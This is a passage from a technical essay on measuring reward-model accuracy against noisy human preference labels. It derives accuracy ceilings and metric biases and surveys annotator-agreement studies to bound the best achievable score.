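The best possible model is therefore the same for both kinds of label. In every pair, the better response is also more likely to be chosen, so a model that always ranks it first maximises both accuracies. Menon and colleagues caution that this applies when the developer can choose from all possible classifiers. If only some classifiers are available, the best model on noisy labels may not be the best on clean ones, as happens when models A and B are the only options.

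Their guarantee covers imperfect models too. In the terms used here, it reads

share of wrong signs ≤ (ceiling − choice accuracy) / (1 − 2 max f)

where max f is the highest flip probability of any pair. In the example max f is 45%, so the divisor is about 0.1. Model A is 2.5 points below the ceiling, which gives a bound of 25%. That is exactly its share of wrong signs, because all its mistakes are on the noisiest pairs. Model B is 8.1 points below the ceiling, so the bound allows up to 81% wrong signs, while the true figure is 15%.

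*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves a similar bound, that the excess error on true labels is at most a fixed multiple of the excess error on noisy labels. But any such multiple becomes infinite if some pairs have choice probabilities arbitrarily close to one half. Clémençon and Vogel (2020), in *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking*, avoid this by assuming that every pairwise probability differs from one half by at least some fixed amount. Human preference data probably violate this assumption, since annotators sometimes split evenly, as in the 11-to-11 vote over two summaries.

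The accuracy identity still gives a weaker guarantee when there are near-ties. Each mistake on a pair with a margin of at least 1 lowers the expected number of matches with observed choices by at least 0.46. If a reward model scores 5 percentage points below the ceiling, such mistakes can therefore make up at most 11% of the test pairs. The score does not usefully limit the number of mistakes at margins near zero.

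All these results assume that f is below one half on every pair. The logistic formula ensures this, but it might not hold for real labellers. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, let the flip probability depend on the true label as well as the item, so the noise can favour one answer. For example, labellers who favour long responses would choose the worse response more often when the better one is shorter. Im and Grigas prove that in the worst case an error proportional to the average noise rate remains, however many noisy labels the developer collects.

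The results of Menon and colleagues do not hold for decision thresholds other than one half, and they hold for AUC only under further conditions.

### Why noisy labels can train a good model but still limit its score

Menon and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with the same logistic flip function that the choice model implies. They drew points from two overlapping clusters in the plane. The sum of a point's two coordinates was its margin, and the sign of that sum was its true label. Points near the boundary had small margins and therefore the noisiest labels. They trained a classifier on 5,000 noisy labels using the Isotron, an algorithm that learns a scoring rule and an increasing curve that converts scores to probabilities. The Isotron does not need the flip function as an input.

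The classifier was 99.46% accurate on 5,000 new points with clean labels. The positions of the clusters imply that about 16% of labels flip. If Menon and colleagues had tested the classifier on labels with the same noise, it would have scored only about 84%, and so would a perfect classifier.

They repeated the experiment with real images of handwritten sixes and sevens, again flipping the labels of the hardest cases most often. The second column below shows the accuracy ceiling for a test set with the same share of flipped labels. The third shows the accuracy they measured on clean labels.

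| Training labels flipped | Ceiling on equally noisy test labels | Measured accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 16% | 84% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 95.7% |
| 39% | 61% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 55% | 80.9% |

Noise harms training, especially once it affects more than a third of the labels, but it lowers the ceiling on measured accuracy much faster than it lowers the classifier's real accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, the classifier misclassifies about 4% of clean cases, yet it would disagree with at least 30% of the labels in an equally noisy test set.

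The digits had a nearly perfect dividing line because the experimenters removed images close to the boundary, but preferences between texts are messier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a much larger experiment with language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, so its scores served as the true reward. For each of 1,000 prompts, a smaller language model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers split into 300 pairs. They labelled the 300,000 pairs in two ways. One set of labels always favoured the response with the higher score. For the other set, they drew each label at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of these labels contradicted the scores.

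They then trained small reward models on increasing numbers of comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored its picks. With clean labels, the best reward achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noisy labels produced the same trend with a somewhat looser fit. The curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 98.9% and 96.3% for one with 1.7 billion.

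These fits describe how the reward grows, so they don't show that the noise was harmless. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. In their mathematical model, noise leaves the form of the growth unchanged. In one of their proofs, this is because each response is scored by the share of comparisons it wins against many others, so the random flips average out as the number of comparisons grows.

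Experiments that corrupt existing preference data also find that training can tolerate a good deal of noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. Swapping 10% of them lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. Predicted reward margins were more sensitive, and in one model they halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. The choice model predicts this pattern because random swaps move every choice probability towards one half without crossing it. At a 16.3% swap rate, a margin of 2 would look like 1.1 but keep its sign.

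Researchers who add noise to training labels often leave the test labels alone. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped only training labels and kept the original test labels as the reference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary and tested the reward model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The model scored 75.7%, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the original labels. An arbitrary label is wrong half the time, so about a quarter of the training labels were wrong. If a quarter of the benchmark's labels had also been wrong, spread evenly over the pairs, the scores would have been about 63% and 67%, and the difference between the models would have been half as large.

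Developers who rely on human choices don't have a clean test set. During training, a reward model can combine evidence from many comparisons, so flipped labels can offset one another. In the test, each verdict is scored against a single label, and a flipped label makes a correct verdict count as an error, however well the model has learned. Adding test pairs makes the measured accuracy more precise but does not raise the maximum expected accuracy. With labels as noisy as those of Aouad and colleagues, a small reward model that ordered every pair the same way as the 70-billion-parameter model would score 66.4%.

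## What happens to recall, precision, false positive rate and AUC

Accuracy is calculated over every test item, recall over only the acceptable responses, and the false positive rate over only the unacceptable ones. The labels determine which group each response belongs to, so choice noise puts some responses in the wrong group. This can make a good reward model look bad, and the size of the effect depends on how many of the test responses are truly acceptable.

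### Each observed class is a mixture

Suppose each item in a test set is one response, labelled positive if a labeller chose it and negative if a labeller rejected it. Most of the chosen responses are acceptable, but some are unacceptable and were chosen because of random error. Let a be the share of chosen responses that are truly acceptable, and b the share of rejected responses that are truly acceptable.

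Now draw a chosen response at random. With probability a it is acceptable, and the reward model accepts it at its true recall. With probability 1 − a it is unacceptable, and the reward model accepts it at its true false positive rate. The same reasoning applies to a rejected response, which gives

choice recall = a × true recall + (1 − a) × true false positive rate

choice false positive rate = b × true recall + (1 − b) × true false positive rate

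Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, treat noisy labels in general this way, with each observed class a blend of the two true ones. The weights follow from Bayes' rule. If a share π of the test items are acceptable and every label flips with probability f, then

a = π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)f]

b = πf / [πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

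Noise lowers recall and raises the false positive rate, multiplying the gap between them by a − b. At f = 50% the two rates are equal, so the test gives no information about the reward model.

Precision needs a separate derivation because it starts from the reward model's verdict. The noise doesn't change which responses enter the calculation, only how many of them count as successes. Choice precision is the average of σ(R), the probability that a labeller accepts the response, over all the responses that the reward model accepts. If f is the same for every item, this becomes

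choice precision = (1 − f) × true precision + f × (1 − true precision)

### The same reward model at different base rates

Suppose every response has a reward of +1 or −1, so 27% of labels flip, and the reward model has a true recall of 90% and a true false positive rate of 10%. The formulas give the following results at different base rates (shares of acceptable responses).

| Truly acceptable | Choice recall | Choice false positive rate | Choice precision | True precision |
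|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 17% | 59% | 69% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 31.5% | 68.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 58% | 72% | 97% |

The reward model is equally good in all three rows, and its accuracy on choices is 68.5% in each. But its recall on choices doubles from the first row to the last, and its false positive rate more than triples.

When only 20% of responses are acceptable, flipped labels on unacceptable responses outnumber correct positive labels, so about 60% of the chosen responses are truly unacceptable. Correctly rejecting these lowers a reward model's recall, so a perfect model would have a choice recall of only 40%. The flawed model gets 42% because it wrongly accepts a tenth of the unacceptable responses, some of which have positive labels. Flips at a constant rate keep models in the correct order by expected accuracy, as Diochnos explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification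 Under Label Noise* (2026), but here recall ranks the flawed model above the perfect one.

The false positive rate has the opposite problem, a floor that no accurate model can get below. With equal classes, 27% of the responses people rejected are truly acceptable, so a perfect reward model accepts them and gets a false positive rate of 27%. Suppose a developer requires a rate below 5% before release. At this noise level, a perfect model would fail whenever more than about 12.5% of the test responses were truly acceptable, and it could pass only by rejecting some of them.

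This matters for the uses Rho and Lee propose. They call the false positive rate the most critical measure of a guardrail's strictness, because they read it as how often bad responses reach users. They recommend recall for judging how quickly a system will find a response it can return. But their model implies that the base rate varies, because the standard for an acceptable response depends on the prompt and is higher for a factual question that needs a precise answer than for a creative task.

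If a developer improves the language model so that 50% of its responses are acceptable instead of 20%, the reward model's false positive rate on choices rises from 17% to 31.5%. The reward model would seem to have deteriorated, although it had not changed. Moving from creative to factual prompts could have the opposite effect. Recall and false positive rates measured on choices can therefore be compared between language models or prompt sets only if the base rate and the noise are similar.

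A related problem arises in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses what happens when the bank uses predictions in place of the missing outcomes. The measured true positive rate for each group of applicants equals the real rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the group's rejection rate, the average prediction error and the share of positive labels. Two groups with the same real rate can then appear to have different rates, just as one reward model appears to have different recall on two prompt sets.

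### When the model and the labellers err on the same responses

The mixture formulas assume that the model's errors and the label flips are independent within each class, acceptable and unacceptable. They therefore apply the model's overall recall to the acceptable responses that labellers chose, as if these were no easier for the model than the acceptable ones that labellers rejected. This is plausible in the example with rewards of +1 and −1, because every response in a class is equally far from zero. It probably fails for real responses, since model errors and label flips should both be most common near a margin of zero.

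The choice model predicts this directly for labellers, and data on pairs of responses support it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators graded each preference from slight to strong. The analysis set aside one annotator's vote and looked at pairs on which all the others favoured the same response. The remaining annotator agreed with them in 96.35% of 3,236 votes when their average grade was weak, and in all 3,929 votes when it was stronger. This selection leaves out the most contested pairs, so the overall rate of disagreement must be higher than these figures suggest.

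This is harder to show for reward models, because most tests score them against the labels whose noise is in question. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, found that reward-model accuracy fell steadily as the labellers' stated preference weakened. Part of that decline must come from the labels, because the highest achievable accuracy is lower on close pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured preference strength by the average score gap from ten reward models, and found that consistency with GPT-4's annotations rose with the gap.

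*CulturalRiddles* (2026) provides cleaner evidence from a different task, in which people and language models judged whether answers to riddles were correct. When two model judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, regardless of the human label. The human judges disagreed on 27% of the answers that split the models, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the models agreed. Answers that are hard for models therefore tend to be hard for people too.

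A developer may not be able to find the noisy items just by looking for reward-model scores near zero. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a large public reward model on pairs of responses judged by four annotators. On pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%. They attribute most disagreement to differences in taste and unclear prompts, not to mistakes.

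When the same responses are hard for both the model and the labellers, scores on choices are better than the mixture formulas predict. Suppose half of the responses in each class have a margin of 2 and the other half a margin of 0.2, and the model makes all its mistakes on the close ones. Its true recall is again 90% and its true false positive rate 10%. With equal classes, choice recall is 70.5%, compared with 67.2% from the formula, and the choice false positive rate is 29.5%, compared with 32.8%. The responses the model wrongly rejects are the ones labellers are most likely to have rejected, so some of its mistakes match the labels.

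This doesn't bring the scores close to the truth. In the example, scoring against choices overstates recall only if more than about 93% of the responses are acceptable, and understates the false positive rate only if fewer than about 7% are. Under the choice model, each label has its own random error. The reward model's mistakes and the label flips are linked only because both are more common on close responses, and here their correlation is just 0.12.

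### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because they often have to judge a new test against an older, imperfect one, called the reference standard. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, pointed out that researchers commonly treat the reference standard as error-free, although it usually misclassifies some patients. Medical researchers call recall sensitivity, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate.

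If a new test and the reference test make unrelated errors, the new test usually looks worse than it is. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* examined five tests for campylobacter, bacteria that infect the gut, on 623 patient samples. One of them, growing the bacteria in a culture, is the usual reference, but it misses some infections. Comparing the other four tests with culture understated their sensitivity and specificity. When a test correctly detects an infection that culture missed, the comparison counts the result as a false positive.

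*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* considers a closer parallel, in which both the new test and the reference depend on unreliable expert interpretation. It finds that the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too low, by an amount that depends on how common the disease is and on kappa, a measure of how far the experts agree beyond chance.

The direction of the bias can change when the two tests tend to make the same errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which 20% of patients are infected. The reference test misses half of the infections but has no false positives, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the measured sensitivity is the correct 80%, because every patient who tests positive on the reference is infected. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4,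 the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the reference also misses most of the infections that the new test misses, so they aren't counted. Specificity is underestimated in both cases.

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, show that even positively related errors do not always make a new test look better than it is. When the test and the reference each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors are moderately dependent, comparison with the reference understates the test's sensitivity if the disease is rare and overstates it if the disease is common. The reverse is true of specificity. With a correlation of 0.4, for example, the apparent sensitivity is 63% when 10% of patients are ill and 87% when 90% are.

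Random choice noise alone would not produce correlations that strong. They could arise if labellers and the reward model share a bias, such as a preference for confident but false answers. The choice model excludes this possibility because it counts anything labellers consistently favour as part of latent reward. But a developer who defines an acceptable answer as a correct one has to consider it. The reward model learned from people much like the test's labellers, so it may well have learned their biases, and its measured recall could then be too high.

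The risk is greater when a language model supplies the test labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge preference pairs with trusted answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair, measured with a set of weaker models, left this correlation almost unchanged, so close pairs alone may not explain it. The correlation between leading and weaker models' errors was only 0.07. A reward model that resembles the judge could therefore get a much more flattering score than one that doesn't.

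### Balanced error, F-score and thresholds

Since recall and the false positive rate are unreliable separately, a developer might combine them. Balanced error is the average of the false positive rate and the share of acceptable responses that the model misses. In their 2015 paper, Menon and colleagues prove that if the flip probability is constant within each class,

choice balanced error = (a − b) × true balanced error + (1 − a + b) / 2

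This relation is linear, so the model with the lowest balanced error on choices also has the lowest true balanced error. In the first example with 20% acceptable responses, the perfect model has a balanced error of 34% on choices and the flawed one 37%, which is the right order. They show that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only balanced error (or a multiple of it) has this linear relation for every noise level and base rate.

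AUC, the probability that a random acceptable response outscores a random unacceptable one, follows the same linear formula as balanced error. Models are again ranked correctly, but their AUC values still depend on the base rate. With rewards of +1 and −1, a perfect model has an AUC of 73% against observed choices when the classes are equally common, and 66% when a fifth of the responses are acceptable. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) shows how to estimate the best reachable balanced error and AUC from soft labels, which are the shares of labellers who gave each answer. Its error bounds widen as either class becomes rare.

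The guarantee for balanced error fails when f varies from item to item, as the choice model implies it does. For example, a test set might have 20% of its responses at R = 1, 30% at R = −0.2 and 50% at R = −1. A strict reward model correctly accepts only the first group, while a lenient one also accepts the second.

| | Strict (correct) | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| True balanced error | 0% | 18.8% |
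| Choice balanced error | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| True F-score | 100% | 57.1% |
| Choice F-score | 47.5% | 61.4% |
| Choice accuracy | 67.7% | 64.7% |

The lenient model has the better balanced error on choices and the better F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the strict model is better only on accuracy.

The best threshold depends on the metric. To maximise accuracy, a model should accept a response if labellers choose it more than half the time, that is, when R is positive. To minimise balanced error, it should accept a response if labellers choose it more often than they choose the average response in the test set. Here labellers choose 41.6% of all responses and 45% of those with R = −0.2, so a model that minimises balanced error accepts responses with R = −0.2 even though most labellers would reject them.

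Menon and colleagues prove a general version in their 2016 paper on item-dependent noise. It also covers items whose true label is uncertain from what the model can observe. Suppose a developer wants to accept items whose true label is positive with probability above t. On noisy labels, the corresponding threshold is

t + f × (1 − 2t)

where f is the flip probability of that particular item. When t is one half, the second term is zero and the threshold stays the same for every item. For any other t, each item needs its own threshold. With t = 30%, for example, an item with f = 12% needs a threshold of about 35%, and one with f = 45% needs 48%. A developer who wants a guardrail to be especially cautious can't simply choose a stricter cut-off on choice probabilities and expect it to have the intended meaning.

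### Why AUC holds up better

AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Menon and colleagues (2016) prove that the scores with the highest AUC on noisy labels also have the highest true AUC, provided labels flip less often the further an item is from the boundary. The logistic choice model meets this condition. In this model, a response with a higher reward is always more likely to be chosen, so ranking responses by choice probability also ranks them by reward and puts every acceptable response above every unacceptable one.

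They also prove that the shortfall in true AUC is at most a fixed multiple of the shortfall on noisy labels. In the example with three groups, the multiple is about 15, which makes the bound too loose to be much use for imperfect models. Three possible rankings of the groups show what can go wrong.

| Ranking, highest score first | True AUC | AUC on choices |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −0.2, −1 | 100% | 68.6% |
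| +1, −1, −0.2 | 100% | 57.4% |
| −0.2, +1, −1 | 62.5% | 61.6% |

The correct order comes first on both measures, as the theorem requires. The second ranking separates acceptable from unacceptable responses perfectly, yet on choices it scores below the third, which places a large group of unacceptable responses above all the acceptable ones. This happens because the second ranking misorders the unacceptable responses among themselves. Labellers choose those with R = −0.2 far more often than those with R = −1, so the misordering lowers AUC on choices but does not affect the true AUC.

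## How noisy human preference labels are and what ceiling they imply

Nobody can directly observe how often real labels contradict the true sign of latent reward, but papers on preference data still quote noise rates. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers that put the rate above 20% in many datasets.

Researchers estimate label noise in different ways. Some count how often two people disagree, some ask the same person twice, and others train a model and count the labels that differ from its predictions. None of these numbers is the average flip probability, but repeated human labels can put bounds on it.

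### How often two people agree

Two people who answered at random would agree on half of all pairs, and actual agreement is often not far above that. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects agreement rates from earlier work: 73–77% for summaries, 63% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 60% for music. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 online workers judged pairs of short responses from the HH-RLHF test set and agreed with the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time.

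Agreement rates depend heavily on whether annotators may declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas written by AI systems, human annotators gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed at most 81% of the time, and the exact figure depends on how many of the identical verdicts were ties.

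*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends reporting agreement with measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, instead of raw percentages. When annotators must pick one of two responses shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) cites a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.25 for DesignPref, a set of 12,000 comparisons of interface designs by 20 designers. This corresponds to about 62.5% agreement.

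Language models agree with one another far more than people do. On 300 response pairs in *TaP* (2025), agreement between language-model judges was consistently above 90%, well above the level among human annotators. The two model judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82% of the time. High agreement makes model labels easier to predict but not necessarily more accurate, since models often share the same errors.

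### How often people agree with themselves

Two people may disagree because they want different things. Asking the same person twice rules out that explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

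Participants compared answers to their own questions twice. In the 75 comparisons where they first stated a preference, they preferred the same response again 51 times (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals.

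Liu and colleagues propose using such repeats to monitor annotators. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator may give a different answer the second time, with probability δ/2. The two answers then agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

An agreement rate of 68% means η(1 − δ) is 0.36. That rate alone can't distinguish annotators who are careful on 36% of pairs and never change their minds from annotators who are always careful but face many close pairs. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for careful annotators, but δ was large for the ten participants unless they were careless most of the time.

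### Do the labels record preferences at all?

Some researchers doubt that every label reflects a preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses on a scale up to 100. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person (19.9%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

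In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases were "non-attitudes", where the content offered no basis for a stable preference, and attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These counts cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

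The wording of a prompt also affects its ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

A change in someone's rating of a response doesn't always change their choice. If the rating falls from 80 to 60, the choice changes only if the alternative is rated between 60 and 80. The random utility model can also represent having no preference, as a pair with a margin of zero and a flip probability of 50%. No model can predict the label of such a pair better than chance, and an estimate of the ceiling should account for that. But sign accuracy is meaningless on these pairs because they have no true sign.

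A stronger challenge to the choice model is that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Random noise around a shared reward would not produce such a systematic difference. However, the scale itself may explain part of it, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators also changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though some close majorities would change whichever annotators were removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

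*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. The experiment adapts a 2005 method in which people chose between photographs of faces, and most failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the one they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. Each of 50 participants compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, participants explained their choice on a new page that showed only the selected response. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response as if the participant had chosen it.

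Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Only an explicit statement that this was not the chosen response counted as an objection. When a questionnaire given afterwards is included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

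The 91% of missed swaps is not a noise rate, because the experimenter never asked participants to choose again and the swap did not change the recorded choice. A person could have a stable preference and still trust a page that misreports it. But the result suggests that written justifications are weak evidence that a label is right, since people can justify a choice they never made.

Preferences may also depend on the medium. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM with two responses each. One group read the responses and another heard a computer voice speak them, with about nine people rating each response in each medium. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance.

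Some of the disagreement between readers and listeners must be noise. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters. It was only 0.24 for a single reader and 0.31 for a single listener, but averaging over about nine people raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, and the rating gaps between responses were this reliable and normally distributed, the groups should have agreed on about 78% of prompts. The expected agreement is probably lower, because some of the variation in ratings is between prompts, which makes the gaps less reliable than the ratings. But a separate analysis also found that the effect of the medium varied between prompts by more than chance would explain, so a test set of written comparisons may be a poor guide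 to the true sign for a voice assistant.

### Noise ratios inferred by a model

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* lists estimated noise ratios of 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, both large sets of human preferences, but only 4% for HelpSteer, in which people graded responses for qualities such as helpfulness. If these ratios were the probabilities that a label is flipped, SHP labels would be nearly random and HelpSteer labels would almost always be right.

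The researchers estimated the noise ratios with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labelling errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the probabilities from a trained classifier, and flags the label if the classifier gives a different one a high probability. The noise ratio is the share of items flagged. A flag can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the classifier is wrong, or that the classifier lacked the information to predict the label.

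Lack of information is a serious problem for HH-RLHF. The table counts 321,600 samples, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the classifier saw each response on its own. But a "chosen" response only beat one particular alternative, which the classifier would not have seen. Suppose labellers never make mistakes and all rewards come from the same distribution. A classifier that knew every reward exactly, but saw one response at a time, could do no better than call a response "chosen" if its reward was above the median. The better of two random responses is above the median only 75% of the time, so a quarter of the labels would contradict this classifier even though every label is correct.

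A flip rate of 39% would also put the ceiling for HH-RLHF at 61%. But the smaller of the two reward models in *Aligning to Illusions* scored above 61% on the test pairs even when 30% of its training labels had been swapped.

The low figure for HelpSteer is also hard to interpret. In their experiments, the researchers turned its helpfulness grades into yes-or-no labels by splitting them at the median. If they did the same for the table, 4% is how often a classifier confidently contradicts a grade, not how often people choose the worse of two responses. This method would also miss a consistent bias. If annotators always gave high grades to long responses, the classifier would learn that rule and Cleanlab would flag almost nothing.

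### From agreement to a ceiling

Agreement between people is more useful than these ratios because it sets limits on the ceiling without a trained model. Suppose a share p of labellers would choose response A over response B. Two labellers agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let d = |2p − 1| be the lead of the more popular response, so a split of 73 to 27 gives d = 0.46. The probability of agreement is then (1 + d²)/2.

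A model that knows the true sign always predicts the more popular response, as long as the majority favours the better one. It matches a single label with probability (1 + d)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

agreement a = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

ceiling = (1 + E[d]) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least a. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √(2a − 1). Together these give

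a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The agreement rates collected by Broukhim and colleagues imply the following ranges.

| Task | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 60% | 60–72% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 63% | 63–75% |
| Summaries, lower figure | 73% | 73–84% |
| Summaries, higher figure | 77% | 77–87% |

For a given rate of agreement between labellers, the ceiling is lowest if every pair is either unanimous or an even split, and highest if all pairs are equally noisy. Real data should fall in between. In the earlier example, where half of the pairs have a margin of 2 and half a margin of 0.2, two labellers agree 64.7% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 64.7% and 77.2%. The actual ceiling is 71.5%.

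Agreement between annotators is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling. When two people disagree, either may have made the unusual choice. A perfect model adds no noise of its own, so it predicts a person's choice better than another person does. In the example, a reward model that scores 68% beats human agreement by more than three points and still has room to improve.

Both limits rest on the assumption that the pairs with repeated labels resemble those in the test set and that the two labels are independent. If both labellers see the responses in the same order, they may share a bias. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters scored whichever response came second 2.6 points higher. A shared order would raise agreement without making the labels easier to predict for a reward model that isn't given the order. When one person labels a pair twice, remembering the first answer can also raise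 agreement.

The upper limit also requires both labels to come from the same kind of labeller, but the 63% for HH-RLHF is agreement between researchers and annotators. If the researchers' tastes differed from the annotators', the annotators may agree with each other more than 63% of the time, and the ceiling could be above 75%. The lower limit still holds, because a researcher's answer is a prediction of the annotator's choice, and no predictor can be right more often on average than one that always picks the response most annotators prefer.

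The same reasoning applies to one person's repeated choices. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs where participants had found one response much better. When participants saw such a pair again, they made the same choice 73.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. The model could therefore be about one point below the best possible score or almost twelve, and the small number of repeats adds further uncertainty.

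A third label per pair makes the estimate of agreement more precise but does not narrow the range, because the chance that three labellers are unanimous is (1 + 3d²)/4, which again depends only on d². At 73% agreement, four labellers will split two against two on 11% of pairs if all pairs are equally noisy, and on 20% if the pairs are a mixture of unanimous ones and coin tosses. With four labels per pair, a developer could therefore count even splits to see which end of the range is more plausible.

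### Estimating the ceiling from several votes

A developer with many votes per pair can estimate the ceiling directly. The ceiling is one minus the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. When the majority favours the better response on every pair, the Bayes error is the average flip probability.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error from soft labels, which here are the shares of labellers who chose each response. The method takes the smaller of the two shares for each pair and averages over all pairs. If 90%, 60% and 45% of labellers choose the first response on three pairs, the smaller shares are 10%, 40% and 45%, so the estimated Bayes error is about 32% and the accuracy ceiling is about 68%. The method needs neither the texts nor a trained model, and it is unbiased if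 the soft labels are the exact choice probabilities.

A handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of those probabilities, and the error biases the estimated ceiling upward. Suppose labellers are evenly split on every pair, so the true ceiling is 50%. With three votes per pair, all three agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The larger share therefore averages 75%, which makes the ceiling appear to be 75%. The table shows the average result for different numbers of votes, calculated from the binomial distribution.

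| Votes per pair | Apparent ceiling when the true one is 50% | Apparent ceiling when the true one is 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 76% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% |
| 50 | 56% | 73% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that this estimate never overstates the Bayes error on average, so it tends to make the ceiling look too high. If a share q of labellers would choose the first option, m votes understate the error on that item by at most

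q(1 − q) / (m × |2q − 1|)

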